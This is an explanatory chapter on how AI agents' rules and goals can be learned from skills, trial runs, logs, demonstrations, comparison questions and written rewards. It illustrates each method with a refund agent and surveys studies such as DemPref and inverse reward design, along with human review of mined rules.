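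A model can already match manual work on one narrow task, writing the short descriptions that help an agent decide when to open a skill. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) tested nine skills in a working product and found that a model's rewritten descriptions were as accurate as manually tuned ones. The average difference was 0.12%, well within the normal variation between runs.

### Skills from trial runs

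The model had no runs to learn from when it wrote these skills, so they don't test inference from behaviour. Other systems revise a skill after reading traces of an agent using it. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent diagnoses what went wrong in the traces, proposes one or two new versions of the skill and tests them. A second agent, which doesn't see the first one's reasoning, can reject a version that makes no real change or is never opened. The system can try up to four new versions of each skill. It also applies this procedure to its own instructions for improving skills.

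The researchers compared several kinds of skill on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each time.

| Source of the skill | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| The model, before attempting the task | 42.9% |
| People | 56.4% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier system that revises skills after trials | 54.5% |
| Skill∞, without improving its own instructions | 55.9% |
| Skill∞, complete | 60.7% |

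Here the same model's skills did worse than no skill when it wrote them unaided, but about as well as people's or better when it could learn from trials. The 4.3-point lead over people's skills amounts to only about four tasks. The comparison also favours the automatic system, which could test its drafts and keep the best. People wrote the SkillsBench skills independently of the benchmark, and might have improved them if they had seen where agents failed.

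Testing drafts can also make progress look greater than it is. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports on two automatically improved skills that each began as three words of text. They beat a hand-written skill on AutoBench by 6.1 and 7.2 percentage points, probably because they led the agent to make changes one at a time. With the hand-written skill, the agent made nearly half of its changes in the same step as another change, compared with 4.3% and 1.5% with the improved skills. The person who wrote the skill by hand had apparently missed a useful rule that trial runs revealed.

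On τ³-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the improved skills scored 60.0% and 68.0%, and the hand-written one scored 69.3%. During development, the improved skills had seemed to gain 10.0 and 6.7 points, but testing several versions and keeping the highest scorer produces some apparent gain by luck. Even if every version had been identical to the original, gains that large would have appeared with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.74.

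These systems also need data on which runs succeeded. In SkillsBench, a program written by people checks the agent's finished work. That program already specifies the result, so the system infers only how to achieve it. A refund agent could use such trials to learn an efficient way to issue refunds, but it would learn to ask for a manager's approval only if the program rejected runs in which it didn't ask.

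### Skills from existing traces

Developers can also derive skills from traces of agents' past work. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a service that does this, which their company, Zep, sells. It learns only from runs whose outcome a tool, an authorised person or an outside system has confirmed; an agent's own report of success doesn't count. It also links the claims in a skill to events in the traces.

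A strong model first attempted the tasks, and the service turned that model's confirmed runs into skills. Three weaker models then attempted the same tasks, and the skills raised their pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. Most of the gain came on tasks the strong model had solved. This shows that a skill can pass on a method that worked, but the experiment didn't test whether skills help with new tasks.

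A skill also has to leave out much of what happened in a run. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared skills with a more direct record of the same traces. The direct record kept failed attempts and irrelevant searches along with the useful steps, and these could make agents run out of time or drift off the task. The study attributes 65.7% of skills' effects to keeping the agent on a reliable procedure and only 4.5% to supplying facts.

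*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a company could learn from ordinary logs. The researchers used 514 simulated support requests from five kinds of business, including a bank, a shop and a hotel booking service. GPT-5.4 first attempted each task several times without a skill, then read a selection of the resulting traces and wrote skills, which the researchers tested on other tasks.

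The experiments varied whether the miner received only successful runs or a mixture of successes and failures, and whether the runs were labelled as such. They also compared skills that list steps in order with skills that describe the records, states and policies of the business. Without a skill, the agent passed 48.9% of the tasks. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Traces the miner read | Skill with ordered steps | Skill describing the business |
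|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | +2.4 | −0.5 |
| Successes and failures, labelled | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| The same successes and failures, unlabelled | +1.0 | −0.4 |

Neither change in the last row is statistically significant, so without labels the mined skills brought no clear overall benefit. Labels improved the result by 3.1 points on average, though part of this may come from the different instructions the miner received with them. This fits what happened when people labelled traces for AutoSpec. Labelling a failed run as a failure lets a miner make more use of it.

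The averages include both gains and losses. With ordered steps from unlabelled traces, the pass rate fell by 3.6 points for a consulting firm's helpdesk but rose by 7.0 points for car insurance. The skill from labelled traces raised the car insurance pass rate by only 3.7 points. In the traces the researchers examined, that skill presented one state's requirement as a general rule, which is wrong for customers in other states. The labels identified which runs had succeeded, but not how widely the reasons for their success applied.

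On a second set of 480 tasks in investment banking, law and management consulting, the agent passed 26.6% without a skill. The best mined skills raised this by 1.6 percentage points, and labels made no clear difference. Skills that described the field tended to do slightly better on these tasks than skills that gave ordered steps, possibly because the work depended more on choosing the right sources and legal requirements than on following a fixed procedure.

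Even the unlabelled condition was easier than mining a company's real logs. The researchers used the outcomes to pick tasks that the agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, then selected three successful runs and two failed ones from each task before hiding the labels. A company that doesn't know which of its runs succeeded can't select them this way.

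## Combining behaviour with questions

If a company's logs don't show which runs went well, the company can ask people who would know. Many methods therefore collect both behaviour and answers, and most treat both as evidence about a single unknown goal. A simpler method is to extract rules from behaviour and ask people to approve them.

### Two kinds of evidence about one goal

The common scheme starts with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. Bayes' theorem then gives

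P(goal | demonstrations, answers) ∝ P(goal) × P(demonstrations | goal) × P(answers | questions, goal).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A program works out the product for every goal and divides each product by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the shop's manager shows the agent how to handle refunds by doing ten herself. Each is a single payment, and she gives approval only for those above $200. Her actions fit two goals, because the limit could apply to each payment or to the total for the order. The developers then ask her what the agent should do if a customer who has already received $150 wants another $150 for the same order. She replies that the second payment needs her approval. Suppose also that each action and each answer matches what she wants 95% of the time.

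| | Limit per payment | Limit per order |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the ten demonstrations (0.95¹⁰) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability of her answer | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.015 | 0.285 |
| Posterior | 5% | 95% |

The demonstrations leave the two goals equally likely, and another hundred single payments would not change that. One answer raises the probability of the goal it supports to 95%, and a second answer supporting the same goal would raise it to 99.7%.

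That second figure relies on the assumption that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's goal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption. If the manager has misunderstood what "the same order" means, she will probably misunderstand it again, and the formula will count one mistake as two pieces of evidence. When the question is a choice between two trajectories, most methods also assume that people answer in the noisily rational way.

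A bigger assumption is that the demonstrations and the answers come from the same goal. Suppose the developers put the clerks' log into the formula and compare "split large refunds" with "get approval for them". At 95% reliability, each of the 95 split refunds multiplies the odds in favour of splitting by 19, and each of the 5 approved ones divides them by 19. Together they multiply the odds by 19⁹⁰, a number with 116 digits. The manager would have to contradict the log in 90 separate answers to make the odds even. The developers can avoid this by assuming that clerks are much less reliable guides to the shop's wishes than the manager, but they need to know that beforehand.

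### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents DemPref, a system for robots that uses this scheme. As with the taxi drivers, the program has to find the weights of known features, such as the robot's distance from an obstacle. It starts by treating all weights as equally likely, updates those probabilities using one or more demonstrations, and then shows the person pairs of trajectories and has them pick the better one in each.

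A comparison conveys at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so it matters which pairs the program shows. The later version by Bıyık and colleagues picks the question with the largest

information gain = program's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty about the answer.

Here are three questions the developers could ask the manager after her ten demonstrations, with uncertainty in bits.

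| Question | Program's uncertainty | Manager's uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a single refund of $500 need approval? | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Does a second $150 on the same order need approval? | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Which of two equally good confirmation emails is better? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program can already predict the manager's answer to the first question. It cannot predict her answer to the third, but neither can she, so she would be answering at random. An earlier method, which scored questions only by how uncertain the program was of the answer, would rate the second and third equally. Bıyık and colleagues prove that under that method no question scores higher than a choice between two identical trajectories. Their example of a useless question is whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

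Each question can also carry a penalty, such as one for the time it takes to answer. DemPref stops asking when no remaining question's value exceeds its penalty.

Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration conveys the same information whenever the person gives it, but a program that has already seen one can choose more informative questions. The argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because DemPref picks each question without planning later ones, and they acknowledge that the resulting sequence isn't guaranteed to be close to the best one.

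In simulation, Palan and colleagues' program learned as much from one demonstration followed by ten comparisons as from 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. More demonstrations did not always help. When a robot arm had to reach a target, the program learned more slowly after three demonstrations than after one. Good demonstrations are hard to give on this task, and three poor ones made the program assign more probability to the wrong weights, as the clerks' log would on a larger scale.

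Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. They gave one system five demonstrations by keyboard, and DemPref one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts so that a simulated person would teach both systems about equally well. The participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). Many struggled to steer the arm, which probably explains much of the difference. They did not find DemPref easier to use, and some complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each comparison.

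The robots trained only on demonstrations often failed. Some had learned to avoid the block so strongly that they never tried to reach the target when the block was closer to the robot than before.

Comparisons can carry more information if the person also gives a reason. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two simulated drives, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible, such as speed or distance from other cars. Their program assumes that people tend to name the feature for which

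weight × difference between the two drives

is largest. In their user study, people preferred the car that had learned from these richer questions to one that had learned from comparisons alone.

A pilot study with a few people unexpectedly found that they chose more reliably when a comparison came with a question about features. The estimated β, which measures this reliability, was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 with the question. If one drive is better by half a unit of reward, people would pick it 69% of the time without the question and 94% with it. Some of the improvement may have come from the program choosing pairs that differed in only a few features. Either way, reliability depends on how a program asks, so using a single fixed β for all questions can be badly wrong.

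### Written rewards as evidence

A written specification can enter the same calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their method inverse reward design. They assume that a designer has certain situations in mind and tends to write a reward function that works well in those. Let r̃ be the written reward, r the true one, and M the situations the designer considered. Let V be the average true reward that an agent would earn in M if it maximised r̃. Then

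P(r̃ | r, M) ∝ exp(β·V),

and by Bayes' theorem

P(r | r̃, M) ∝ P(r) × exp(β·V) ÷ Z(r),

where Z(r) adds up exp(β·V) over all the reward functions the designer could have written.

Only behaviour in M affects V. If two candidates for the true reward differ only in how they score something that never occurs in M, the written reward is not evidence for one over the other. In the paper's example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and forgets about lava. Her test maps contain no lava, so any penalty for it would have led to the same behaviour on them. The robot should therefore treat the missing penalty as an oversight rather than as permission to cross lava.

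The sum Z(r) is usually too hard to calculate exactly. One of the paper's shortcuts is to have an agent maximise the written reward in M and treat the resulting behaviour as if it were β demonstrations. The more the developers trust the designer, the larger β is.

To act on the result, the robot draws a sample of probable true rewards and takes the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample. In simulation it reliably avoided lava when it had a separate signal for each kind of ground. It did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets. The program then had to find a reward for the raw signals that would explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels, and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

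This is useful for the fraud rule, which neither mining nor inverse reinforcement learning could recover. If the developers wrote a reward function with the 1,000 logged cases in mind, the method would leave the reward for paying a flagged account undetermined, because no flagged account appeared in those cases. A cautious agent that could see the flag would hold the refund back, but it would also hold back a refund to the first customer who paid with a new kind of card. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the same of their robot, which would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this. Their experiments had no human designers, so they don't show how well the formula describes a real designer.

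Designers normally adjust one reward function until it works in every test situation, but a change that fixes one situation often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested letting people write a separate reward function for each situation. A program then multiplies the probabilities of all the written rewards to find a true reward that would explain them together.

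Thirty people tried both methods on five small grid maps, and 60 tried both on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Averaged over the two studies, using separate rewards took 51.4% less time than the usual method and lowered the robot's regret in new situations by 69.8%. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by not behaving optimally. People also found the separate method much easier. On the grid maps, its average rating for ease and speed was 5.49, against 2.35 for the usual method.

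In further studies with five kinds of terrain, separate rewards helped when each map contained three or four kinds, but made little difference when each contained two or all five. This is because maps with only two kinds are easy anyway, while a map with all five is as hard as the whole set. The time saving was also clear only with five maps, not with three, seven or nine.

Ratner and colleagues showed participants the route the robot should take, so the study tested how well people could express a known goal in numbers. A manager could similarly consider closed cards and large refunds separately for the refund agent, but someone would still have to think of including a flagged account.

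### Questions about what the demonstrations left unclear

Two systems from 2026 try to work out which features a person's demonstrations failed to convey, and then ask about them. The first, which Merker and colleagues published in May, looks at how much each feature varies, such as the distance from the laptop in their coffee cup example. A language model first removes features that don't matter for the task. The program then compares the variation in each remaining feature with the variation produced by simulated people who did or did not pursue that feature. Finally, the robot names the unclear feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

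Twelve people tested the requests by guiding a real robot arm by hand. They began with no explanation, a display of what the robot had learned so far, or a sentence naming the unclear feature. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the behaviour that the learned reward selected, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best trajectories.

| Before the new demonstrations | Average change |
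|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 |
| The robot shows what it has learned | −0.016 |
| The robot names the unclear feature | +0.021 |

The third result is small but significantly better than the others, and it depends on how the program uses the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the program treats it as the one the person attended to and largely ignores the others in the new demonstrations. Without this adjustment, the change was −0.017. When all three conditions included the adjustment, the differences between them were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using information about what the person was trying to show.

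The sentence changed what people did. Those who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem. But naming the feature did not reduce people's workload, and overall they liked it no better than watching the robot. Five people preferred the sentence, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no explanation.

Asking for more demonstrations means relying on someone who has already had trouble giving them. The second system, presented in October in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), asks for comparisons instead. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the clear features, discards what they suggested about the unclear ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have a weight near zero. It then chooses comparisons by information gain, which mostly selects pairs that differ in the unclear features. The robot can also tell the person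 which feature to focus on.

In simulation, the corrected starting point improved the selected behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with starting from the uncorrected demonstrations. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. In a user study, 12 people each answered ten comparisons per task. Both the corrected starting point and the explanations led to significantly better rewards, and each worked better with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload, though people again showed no clear overall preference for them.

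Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8, against 31.7 for the separate group who had guided the robot arm in the May study. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

Focusing on one feature has a drawback, because if people judge only the distance from the laptop, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulation, when only one feature was unclear, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant said they weren't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

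In both user studies, the researchers specified which feature was unclear to the system and told participants everything the robot should take into account. The studies therefore show what happens once a program has the right question to ask, and only the simulations test whether it can detect an unclear feature. On the refund log, that detection would probably miss the features that matter most. The clerks split large refunds very consistently, which looks like careful attention to what the shop wants, and the fraud flag never varies. The program would ask about neither, even though a feature can be steady because of care, a shared bad habit or a situation that never changed.

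### Working with a rule learner

People can also build rules together with a learning program, adding their own and revising what the program proposes. Webb, Wells and Zheng (1999) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Integrating Machine Learning with Knowledge Acquisition*, using software called The Knowledge Factory. People who had the learning program's help produced more accurate rules in less time than those who worked without it, and found the combined method less difficult.

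This is encouraging because expert-written rules had often done worse than learned ones in earlier comparisons, and here the person did not have to compete with the program. But the refund shop lacks feedback on accuracy in known cases. If a clerk and a learning program both aimed to match the log, they would soon agree on splitting refunds.

### Having people approve mined rules

The combination that takes the least work is to have a program mine rules and a person review them. Gabel and Su, in *Testing Mined Specifications*, write that a programmer may check a mined rule by reading the code to see what would happen if the software broke it, comparing the rule with known requirements, or asking an expert. They call such checking essential but expensive and error-prone.

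*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) measured how accurately people judge invariants that a tool has inferred from program runs. Across two studies, 30 people judged invariants from three Java programs. On average, they accepted between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect invariants, depending on the program and the study. They also rejected some of the correct ones.

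Formal notation makes the task harder still. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people to judge whether rules written in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic, would keep an agent safe and let it succeed in a simple game of capture the flag. They were right only 45% of the time on average. They leaned towards approving, so they did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. They were also about as confident when wrong as when right, so a reviewer's confidence is little help in deciding which approvals to trust.

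On the three Java classes, Kang and Lo's tool left 125 false rules unrefuted alongside 133 true ones, so 48% of the remaining rules were false. If a reviewer kept all the true rules and accepted false ones at the rates Staats and colleagues found, between 33 and 73 false rules would survive, making up 20% to 36% of the approved list. That is an improvement, but developers may stop questioning the list once a person has approved it.

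A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently accepts 40% of false rules, they will both accept only 16% of them. But two clerks from the same shop would probably both accept the rule about splitting refunds.

Gabel and Su propose replacing some of the human checking with an experiment. Their tool changes a program so that it breaks the mined rule, then runs the program's tests. One rule required calling *reset* before *execute*. When the tool reversed the order, the program crashed, which supports the rule. In another case, two settings had always occurred in the same order, but the program passed its tests with the order reversed, so the tool classed that rule as false.

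On the refund system, this method would correctly discard the splitting rule if the software could pay $300 in one go without failing a test. But it would also discard the lookup rule if the software could pay without a lookup. The method identifies only what the software needs in order to work, and the shop has other requirements too.

### Making rules easier to judge

How developers present a rule can change how well people judge it. "Refunds above $200 go out as two payments" sounds like a technical detail, and a busy manager might assume that the card company requires it. She would be more likely to object if they showed her a case: "A customer is owed $300. The agent sends $150 twice, and nobody asks you. Is that all right?" The case shows what the rule would do and includes the fact she cares about, which is that nobody asks her.

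The robot studies support this indirectly. People chose more reliably when Basu and colleagues' program showed options that differed in few respects and asked for a reason. They also found comparisons easier when the robot told them what to look at. For a mined rule, developers could show two cases that differ only in whether the agent follows it. The participants in these studies were not approving mined rules, however, so developers should test the format on some rules they already know to be false.

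Better presentation can't help with rules missing from the list. In the refund example, the reviewer sees three rules at a threshold of 0.9.

| Rule | On the mined list | If the manager reviews it | If a clerk reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order first | Yes | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Phone the customer if the card is closed | Yes | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Split refunds above $200 in two (not wanted) | Yes | Rejects it, if she sees what it does | May keep it |
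| Get approval above $200 | No | Still missing | Still missing |
| Refuse refunds to flagged accounts | No | Still missing | Still missing |

Having the right person approve the rules can remove the false one. It also adds the two rules that the manager forgot to mention in her interview, because recognising a familiar step is easier than recalling it. But if she only approves or rejects the rules the developers show her, the specification will lack both rules that protect the shop's money. The developers have to ask her separately what is missing, preferably before she sees the list, because a tidy list can look complete.

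The developers can then check each rule she states against the log. The approval rule held in only 5 of 100 cases, a conflict too large to overlook easily. When they ask why, they will find out about the split payments without anyone having to spot a bad rule on a list. The fraud rule has no cases, so they know they need to create one before they can test the agent. A program that merged her answers and the log into one probability would have hidden the conflict about approvals. With 95 split refunds against a single statement, its result would have matched the clerks' practice rather than her rule.
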